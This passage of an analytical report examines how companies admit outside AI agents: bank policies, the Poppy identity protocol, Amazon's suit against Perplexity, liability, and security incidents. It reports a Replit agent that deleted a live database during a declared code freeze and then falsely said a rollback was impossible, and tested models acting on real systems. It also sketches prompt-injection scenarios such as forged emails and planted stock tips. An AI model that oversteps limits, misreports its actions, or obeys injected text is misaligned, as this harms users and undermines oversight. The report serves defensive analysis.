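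JPMorgan does support data sharing through open banking providers, companies that pass account data to other apps with the customer's authorization. Meta's personal agent, Muse, already uses one of these companies, Plaid, to see users' balances, transactions and investments. So a JPMorgan customer's agent may still be able to read account data, even though it can't log in. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks restricted agents.

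The broker Charles Schwab also blocks unauthorized agents that try to log in for customers. A Chinese news report, 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), says that chief executive Rick Wurster objected to agents using customers' credentials inside Schwab's systems without Schwab's control, not to AI itself. Schwab plans its own MCP server, which would let outside models retrieve balances and investment research but not transfer money.

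The positions of Citigroup and Bank of America are less clear because the accounts are second-hand. According to 财联社, Citi does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions directly on its digital banking platform. Bank of America has also restricted access, but its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has made the narrower point that a person should take part in authorizing a payment before money leaves. An agent that prepares a payment for the customer to confirm could meet his condition. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley also restricts outside tools.

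There is little public evidence of the harm these firms want to prevent. The news site Axios reported that outside agents had accessed customers' accounts and that some appeared to have exceeded their instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections of these agents. The banks' concern is still reasonable, because an agent with a customer's password can do anything in the account that the customer can.

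In August, the German bank Scalable Capital chose instead to let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which can analyze a portfolio, set up savings plans and place trades. The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistant can't make payments or withdraw money.

| Firm | Reading by outside agents | Actions by outside agents |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Through open banking providers, but not with the customer's login | Blocked |
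| Schwab | Planned, for balances and research | No transfers under the plan |
| Citi | No logins to customers' accounts | No direct transactions on its digital platform |
| Bank of America | Restricted | A person should help authorize payments |
| Scalable Capital | Portfolio analysis | Trades that the user approves, but no payments or withdrawals |

Scalable's rule makes theft harder because the assistant can't send money out of the account, but it does less to prevent bad trades. An attacker who owns a rarely traded share could plant text recommending it, then sell as customers' purchases push up the price. Each customer would see a real share and a correct amount in the confirmation prompt, and might approve the purchase because they trust the analysis that the attacker has influenced.

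### How an agent can identify itself

An owner that wants to admit some outside agents needs to know which agent is asking and what the customer has allowed it to do. Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, is an open standard for this. Meta and Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, announced it on October 6, 2026, with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Sierra's page of posts by its co-founder Bret Taylor dates version 1.0 to November 13.

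Suppose the paper supplier adopts Poppy, and a customer asks an agent to reorder paper. The agent first reads a file at a fixed location on the supplier's website. The file lists the permissions an agent can request and the ways it can interact with the supplier, such as an MCP server, ordinary web pages or the supplier's own agent. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reproduces an example from the specification in which reading orders and changing them are separate permissions. The example marks changing orders as irreversible and describes both permissions in plain language so that customers understand what they are granting.

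The agent then opens a session, which it can begin as a guest. Guest access is enough to check stock or a returns policy, according to Dina (2026) in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. The agent identifies itself by signing its request with a private key that only its developer should hold. The supplier checks the signature and decides whether to allow that agent.

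*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes software kits that implement the October draft. With each request, the agent must prove again that it holds the right key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The kits also give each company a different identifier for the same customer, so two companies can't use that identifier to match their records.

To get access to the customer's account, the agent sends the customer to sign in on the supplier's own page. There the customer chooses whether the agent can view the account, make changes, or both. The supplier gets this permission directly from the customer, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's word, and the agent doesn't need to see the customer's password. Poppy also lets a company accept agents that sign in with the customer's email and password, but that would bring back some of the problems JPMorgan wants to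 avoid.

A session token is short-lived, but signing in gives the agent access until the customer or the company revokes it. If a customer lets an agent reorder paper once, the agent may still be able to change orders months later. The supplier could reduce this risk by ending unused access after a set time.

Permission to change orders doesn't prove that the customer agreed to a particular order. Charles's kits include an extension for this, in which the company proposes an exact action and the person approves that version. According to PyTorchKR, signed approvals and payments tied to an approval are still on Poppy's roadmap. Until Poppy adds them, a company that wants proof of approval can collect it on its own page.

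The financial technology company Mercury relies on its customers' existing approval rules. Their agents can use Poppy to check balances and request payments, and Mercury says it sends the money only after the request passes the account's approval policy. The protection this gives depends on the policy. For example, a threshold for single payments won't stop an agent that splits a large sum into small ones.

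Poppy's backers say that Muse looks for a Poppy file on every site it visits, that every Shopify store publishes one automatically, and that there are more than 100 design partners. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores and Mercury on November 17, all four files used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't have used them. A company can also be a partner without having opened its systems. The lender Synchrony, which Sierra lists among the companies using Poppy, says it is exploring how agents could help customers find products.

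Owners may need to support other standards. One is Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Stripe and Shopify have joined. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), an independent comparison, explains that Visa's protocol proves an agent's identity, while Poppy covers whether the customer has let the agent act on their account and how much it may do.

### What identification leaves unproved

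An agent can identify itself correctly, have the customer's permission and still be insecure. Suppose the customer's agent reads a forged email saying that the office has moved, then changes the delivery address and orders $3,000 of paper. The paper goes to a thief, even though the signature is valid and the customer allowed the agent to change orders. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the supplier can't inspect or fix the agent.

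AIP, a separate identity protocol in a draft on the website of the internet standards body IETF (2026), can prove that a named person authorized an agent and that the agent has particular capabilities, but it explicitly leaves prompt injection out of scope. Agents that "meet a published standard" may therefore have shown only that they sign in correctly, which is much easier than resisting attacks.

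Identification also improves security, because the supplier can limit each agent's requests, block one agent without blocking its customer, and tell the developer when something goes wrong. If 200 customers' agents from the same developer all start changing delivery addresses on the same afternoon, the supplier can suspend that developer's agents. If the customers had shared their passwords with the agents instead, the changes would appear to come from the customers themselves.

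A certificate or an insurance policy could fill part of the gap, but none of the five financial firms, nor Mercury, has publicly named either as a reason to grant access. Their stated conditions concern how an agent signs in, what it can reach and who approves its actions. A bank might still ask a developer for an audit or insurance in private contract negotiations.

A company using Poppy chooses which agents to allow, so it could admit only those with an AIUC-1 certificate. It would still have to check that each certificate covers the agent that signed the request. A read-only limit on the owner's server is easier to verify and applies equally to good and bad agents, which may be why owners have started with that. Insurance would matter more if they began to let outside agents move money.

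### Security and competition

An owner may also want to keep outside agents away from its customers for commercial reasons. Schwab is promoting its own AI assistant, Charley, while blocking unauthorized ones. Banks have another reason to worry, because an agent that can move money could keep moving it to whichever account pays the most interest.

Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that this could drain banks of cheap deposits. According to Apollo figures reported by 财联社, the average American checking account pays about 0.1% interest, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3–5%. A customer with $10,000 could therefore earn about $320 to $490 more a year by moving it, and the bank would lose a deposit it could lend out while paying almost no interest on it. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the worry completely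 overblown, since customers can already find better rates online and switch quickly. But many customers never bother, and an agent would remove most of the effort.

The banks' rules are consistent with either motive. JPMorgan's support for open banking suggests it isn't trying to keep customers' data entirely to itself. But an agent that can only read balances can't move deposits to a rival, so the rule that protects customers from unauthorized transfers also protects the bank's funding.

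A better test is whether an owner lets outside agents qualify for access under the same security condition as its own agent. If Schwab let its assistant, Charley, transfer money after the customer confirmed on Schwab's page, but refused every outside agent the same arrangement, security would be a weaker explanation for the refusal. It would still be a possible one, because Schwab can monitor and correct its own assistant. The owner could answer the objection by publishing what an outside developer would have to show.

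The companies promoting access have commercial interests too. Meta wants Muse to work everywhere, and Sierra sells companies agents that can deal with personal agents. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions, which would give power to whoever sets them. A supplier adopting Poppy should therefore check that the recommended permissions are no broader than the usual task requires.

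### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity to keep out the assistant in Perplexity's AI-enabled browser, an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order while the case continues. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and its California equivalent. Amazon had told Perplexity by letter to stop, and in her view the agent's visits after that were unauthorized even though the users wanted them. The appeals court put her order on hold while it considered the case.

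On August 4, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel canceled the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win on either law because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

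This reasoning may not extend to agents that work differently. According to a passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon. A court might reach a different result for an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers and logs in from there. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented.

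Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. On September 10 the court left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the panel sent the case back to the lower court. For now, Perplexity's assistant can keep shopping on Amazon for its users without breaching an injunction.

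The ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity makes it harder for site owners to rely on a warning letter and the federal anti-hacking law to keep out an agent like Perplexity's. They can still try to detect agents and turn them away, as JPMorgan does, and a claim that an agent's user broke the site's terms would raise different legal questions. The panel considered two laws at an early stage of one case, and it didn't order Amazon to make its website work with agents. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in concluding that site owners now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

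### Who bears the loss

The Ninth Circuit decided who "accessed" a computer under anti-hacking laws, not who pays for a mistaken order or a stolen balance. Even if the user is the one who enters the website, the ruling doesn't make the user liable for whatever the agent does there. Dimon, though, has said that customers who let an outside agent into their bank accounts are responsible for that decision.

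According to 财联社, no federal law fully sets out how an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and its user should share responsibility for losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in September that AI companies should not receive immunity, and that the best way to keep AI products safe is to make developers answer for them. According to AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, it is also unclear who is liable for a transaction, because current systems can't securely confirm an agent's authority.

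Suppose a customer asks an agent to order 50 boxes of paper, and it orders 500. The extra boxes cost $9,000, and the supplier can't take them back. If the agent used the customer's password, the supplier's records may show only that the customer logged in and placed an order. Poppy's records could show which agent placed the order and that the customer had let that agent change orders, but not that the customer wanted 500 boxes. The supplier would have a stronger case if its own page had shown the customer the quantity and price and recorded their approval.

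The customer could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but under a liability cap like OpenAI's, a customer paying $20 a month would get back at most $240. The supplier and the customer would have to settle the rest between themselves. A supplier that admits outside agents should state in its terms who pays for an agent's mistakes, and set an order limit low enough that either side could afford a mistaken order.

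## What security incidents show about access conditions

Liability terms matter only after something has gone wrong. Three well-documented incidents suggest which access conditions could have prevented or limited the harm. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from the sales-software company Salesloft to copy data from hundreds of its customers. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's business systems.

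In all three incidents, the damage depended on how much a piece of connected software could access. Replit's agent acted against its user's wishes. The Salesloft thieves took over the access that customers had given to a chatbot, so no agent had to misbehave. In the Anthropic case, the agents belonged to the intruder.

### The agent that deleted a live database

Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no more changes. The agent deleted the production database, which holds an app's live data, and then reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, show that the rollback worked.

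The code freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was then using one database for previews, testing and production. An agent with permission to change test data could therefore change live data too. Lemkin probably couldn't have prevented this by narrowing the agent's permissions, because the platform hadn't separated test data from live data.

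Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company's fixes included automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025). Masad also promised to enforce code freezes, according to Tom's Hardware.

Under Replit's current rules, the agent can't modify the production database directly. But when someone publishes the app, structural changes to the development database carry over to the production one, including deleted columns and tables. A company should therefore have a person check for deletions before publishing, which happens much less often than editing during development.

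Heise notes that Lemkin's project was a demo app with a backup, though he lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack dismisses the episode as largely a social media storm and faults Lemkin for believing the agent's statement about the rollback. That criticism is partly fair, since an agent's account of its own mistake is poor evidence. But the loss was small because of the backup, and the same permission could have been ruinous for a company without one.

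A year later, during model testing, Anthropic described a limit that the environment didn't enforce, much as Lemkin had. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company's prompt described a simulated environment with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

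### Stolen tokens and the company they didn't work on

Drift is Salesloft's AI chatbot for marketing. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and customer records. Each connection relied on a token. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, intruders had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment in August and took customers' tokens. They used the tokens from August 8 to 18.

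Google's threat researchers found that the attackers exported large volumes of data, mainly to look for more credentials (ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data*). Salesloft's advisory, quoted in Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* (2025), mentions passwords and access keys for cloud services. The theft could therefore spread to systems that were never connected to Drift.

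The Salesloft breach affected more than 700 organizations. Trend Micro names several security companies among them, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. It also names SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer whose token apparently still worked. Revoking that token when the contract ended would have taken little effort and prevented SpyCloud's loss.

For current customers, narrower permissions would have reduced the loss. A marketing chatbot needs to look up and record sales contacts, but it rarely needs to export a company's records in bulk. A confirmation prompt in the chatbot would not have stopped the thieves, because they sent their requests straight to Salesforce.

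The identity company Okta, also a Drift customer, provides the clearest case of an access condition stopping an attack. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that its security team found logs of attempts to use a stolen Drift token on one of its Salesforce accounts. The attempts failed because the account accepted connections only from approved IP addresses, the numbers that identify where on the internet a request comes from.

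The attackers tried a real token and the receiving system rejected it, while the same campaign succeeded at hundreds of other companies. This is better evidence for a control than most security companies can offer. The other companies could have set the same address restriction. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) points out that Drift's address ranges were available before the attack and that Salesforce let customers restrict connections by address.

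The restriction required Okta to route its employees through a private network with known addresses, and Okta says many software suppliers don't offer such restrictions. This account of its success is Okta's own, and the company sells identity products. Okta also reports that it escaped a similar token theft at the software company Gainsight that autumn, but that case is weaker evidence because Okta doesn't mention any attempt to use its Gainsight token.

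An address restriction doesn't block malicious requests that come from an approved address. The thieves would have got past it if they had sent their requests from Drift's own servers. Prompt injection gets past it too, because a manipulated invoice agent still calls the payment system from its usual address. The restriction that protected Okta would stop a thief who copied the agent's token and used it elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying a forged invoice.

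### The intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral tested Anthropic's systems under a bug bounty program. The *Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and most public accounts draw on the newspaper's story. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Cathedral's agents found ways in through flaws in third-party business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages.

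Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contact details and some basic user account records. It said the researchers hadn't reached Claude users' conversations, source code or model weights (a model's trained parameters). It also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

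An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. The Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

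The companies disagree about how serious this was. In its draft, Cathedral calls the weakness of ordinary business software a "wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke the program's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum (Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

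Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how the incident is described. Cathedral sells cybersecurity tools, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the draft at the newspaper's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said connected third-party applications are a difficulty for companies in general, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

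It is hard to say which condition would have helped most, because neither the suppliers nor the flaws are public. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage if a tool for recording meetings could also read salary data, but they might not have if the flaw was in the salary software itself. The intrusion also does not show how well Anthropic had protected its model weights. Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it accessed, so it may not have tried to go further.

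### Matching the harm to the missing condition

| Incident | Access that existed | Conditions in place | Conditions missing | What would have limited the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could change the live database | A written code freeze, and a backup | A separate live database and an enforced freeze | Blocking the agent's changes to live data |
| Drift: affected customers | Tokens that opened Salesforce data | A token check, which the stolen tokens passed | Limits on where a token worked and, at SpyCloud, revocation | Address restrictions, narrower permissions and limits on exports |
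| Drift: Okta | A token for Salesforce | Connections only from approved addresses | None that the attackers could use | The address restriction, which stopped the attempt |
| Anthropic | Third-party software connected to business systems | Monitoring and a same-day cut-off | Unclear while the flaws remain undisclosed | Better supplier management, and possibly narrower connections |

Narrower or better-enforced permissions would have limited the harm at Replit and at Drift's customers. At Replit, an enforced confirmation before any deletion might also have prevented the loss, if Lemkin had read the prompt. But he had already forbidden all changes, so asking him again would have added little beyond the risk that he would approve the deletion by mistake.

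None of the three incidents needed a human confirmation to catch it. The closest real example of one that did is the safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox. If she wanted the agent to delete some messages, a permission to delete would also have covered the ones she wanted to keep, but a prompt listing the messages could have let her exclude those. A confirmation could also catch the subscription renewal in OpenAI's hypothetical example.

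Neither permissions nor confirmation would have stopped the original theft from Salesloft. Its customers could limit what someone with a stolen token could access, but not control how well Salesloft protected the tokens. The same may be true of the Anthropic intrusion, if the flaws let Cathedral bypass the software's own access checks. In such cases, a company depends on its suppliers to fix flaws and on its own monitoring to detect an intruder.

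Three incidents can't show how common each kind of failure is. They became public because something went visibly wrong or, in Okta's case, because the company chose to publish a failed attack. A company whose confirmation rule stops a bad payment has little reason to announce it, so public cases probably understate how much confirmation helps.

### What a certificate could have told the buyer

Coverage of the incidents contains little information about which security certificates Replit, Salesloft and Anthropic held at the time. Three companies are also too few to show whether certification reduces harm, even if all had held the same certificate.

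An audit for a security certificate might have found weaknesses in how Salesloft protected tokens. But it wouldn't have covered whether a customer restricted the addresses from which Drift could connect to its Salesforce account, which is the setting that protected Okta. At Replit, a general security audit could have covered staff access and whether backups existed without examining whether the agent could delete live data.

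Okta asks its critical software suppliers for features that include central login, automatic removal of old accounts, access restrictions by IP address and client, and detailed logs. A buyer can test each of these before connecting anything, and can ask for them even if the supplier is certified.

### How many companies enforce these conditions

The most detailed survey is *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) from the identity-security company Teleport. A market research firm interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025, all from organizations with at least 500 employees. The survey covers AI in company infrastructure, which includes systems for searching internal documents as well as agents.

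| Practice | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| AI has more access than a person in the same role would get | 70% |
| Heavy use of static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived tokens | 67% |
| AI changes infrastructure without human review at least monthly | 43% |
| No formal rules for AI, or only informal guidelines | 43% |
| AI never makes such changes without review | 12% |
| Automated controls that prevent violations | 3% |

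The 3% figure suggests that few companies have anything like the run-time permission systems that researchers have tested. The 43% for unreviewed changes is harder to judge because the survey counts all such changes alike. Restarting a stuck server without asking anyone may be sensible, but changing who can read the payroll is not. Another 7% of organizations didn't know how often their AI made unreviewed changes.

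The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) also found that most agents lack an identity of their own and inherit existing permissions, often from a person or a shared account. Aembit, which sells identity management for software, sponsored that survey. Both sets of findings would help sell the sponsors' products, though they may still be correct.

### Do broad permissions cause more incidents?

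In Teleport's best-known result, 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI reported a security incident, about 4.5 times the 17% among those that limited AI to the access its task needed.

The percentages are shares of organizations, not numbers of incidents. An organization with one minor incident counts the same as one with 20 serious ones. The survey therefore can't show that over-privileged AI leads to 4.5 times as many incidents or 4.5 times as much damage, although Teleport (2026) announced the result as "4.5x more security incidents" and InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) repeated the claim.

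The figures also appear to include incidents that nobody had confirmed. Across the whole survey, 35% of organizations had a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one, which makes 59%. If s is the share of organizations with over-privileged AI, the two incident rates should average out to the overall rate:

76% × s + 17% × (1 − s) = 59%.

This gives s ≈ 71%, close to the 70% who said their AI had more access than a person in the same role. If the right-hand side included only the confirmed 35%, s would be about 31%, which doesn't match any figure in the survey. So the 4.5-fold difference probably includes both confirmed and suspected incidents.

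The match with the 70% also suggests that Teleport defined "over-privileged" as having more access than a person, which isn't quite the same as having more than the task requires. A system that looks for intruders, for example, may need to read every server's logs, though no single employee would need to.

On this reading, the group with limited access contained about 59 organizations, and its 17% incident rate represents about 10 of them. If the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. Even 28% is far below 76%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

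A more serious problem is that the groups may differ in other ways. A company whose agents manage its servers has to grant more access than one that uses AI only to search its manuals, and it has many more opportunities for an incident. It would tend to report more incidents even if its permissions were perfectly chosen.

Correlations in Teleport's data don't necessarily show what causes incidents. Organizations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the others, possibly because they use AI more. Rates also varied by industry, from 84% in financial services to 36% in media and entertainment, and Teleport suggests that financial firms are further along in adopting AI.

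By a standard rule from epidemiology, a single hidden factor could explain the whole gap only if it raised the incident rate at least 4.5 times and was at least 4.5 times as common in the over-privileged group. Incident rates differ 2.2-fold with confidence and at most 2.3-fold between industries, so neither factor looks strong enough by itself. The amount and type of work that companies give their AI might be strong enough, and several smaller factors could also explain the gap together.

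The rule doesn't help if the answers are biased, and they could be, because the same person described both the permissions and the incidents. Someone whose company has just had an incident has probably looked closely at what the AI could reach and found it was too much. Someone at a company without one may assume its permissions are fine. That would produce a gap even if both companies had granted the same access.

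The survey doesn't establish that over-privileged AI systems cause higher incident rates, though Teleport, which commissioned it and sells tools for limiting access, said in the headline of its announcement that they "drive" them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* used the same verb. It is reasonable to believe that broad permissions make incidents worse, because the Drift theft shows how they can and benchmark tests suggest the same. But a company shouldn't expect its incident rate to fall from 76% to 17% after it tightens permissions.

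A large company could produce better evidence itself by narrowing the permissions of a randomly chosen half of its agents, then comparing unauthorized actions, losses and unfinished tasks between the two groups over the next few months. Random selection would make the groups similar in how much work they do and how risky it is. Serious incidents may be too rare to compare this way, so the company would also need to send both groups harmless test attacks.

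### Delayed work and unapproved tools

Access conditions can also push people towards tools without any. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study in which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations. Some of these organizations still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, it takes more than six weeks in total, and some teams stop asking for approval.

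Companies call this shadow AI, meaning the use of AI tools that the employer hasn't approved. One executive in the study estimated that the problem is ten times as large as it was with earlier unapproved software. The chief information officer of Boston University estimated that 40–50% of people there use AI at least weekly, with some of that use "going rogue". Both figures are personal impressions. AWS sells AI services, so it benefits if companies approve projects faster.

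An employee who pastes supplier contracts into a personal chatbot account may disclose them, and the company will have no log of it. But the chatbot can't make payments unless the employee also gives it access to the payment system. Strict conditions on an approved agent's payments are therefore less likely to push employees towards unapproved tools than strict conditions on reading and drafting, which employees can easily do with another tool.

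A simple calculation shows when stricter rules become counterproductive. Suppose strict rules prevent 80% of the expected harm from approved agents, but a share u of the work moves to unapproved tools, where the rules prevent nothing. The harm that remains is

0.2 × (1 − u) + u = 0.2 + 0.8u.

If looser rules would prevent 50% of the harm and drive nobody away, the strict rules do worse once u exceeds 37.5%. The threshold would be higher if unapproved tools had less access than approved ones. Few companies know their u, but they can estimate it from network records or an anonymous staff survey.

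Companies can reduce the delay without dropping the conditions. Markovic describes how the Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts proposed uses of AI by whether they involve personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination has a preset risk level and set of controls, so reviewers don't have to start from scratch every time. Under a similar system, a team could start using an agent to label invoices within days, but would have to wait for a full review before letting it pay them.

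The AWS study also recommends giving a new agent little freedom at first and more as it proves reliable, "like probation for a new hire". A trial period can reveal ordinary mistakes, but it is less useful against prompt injection, because an agent may process a thousand genuine invoices correctly and then follow instructions in the first forged one. A good record can justify fewer checks on routine work, but the cap on payments should stay.
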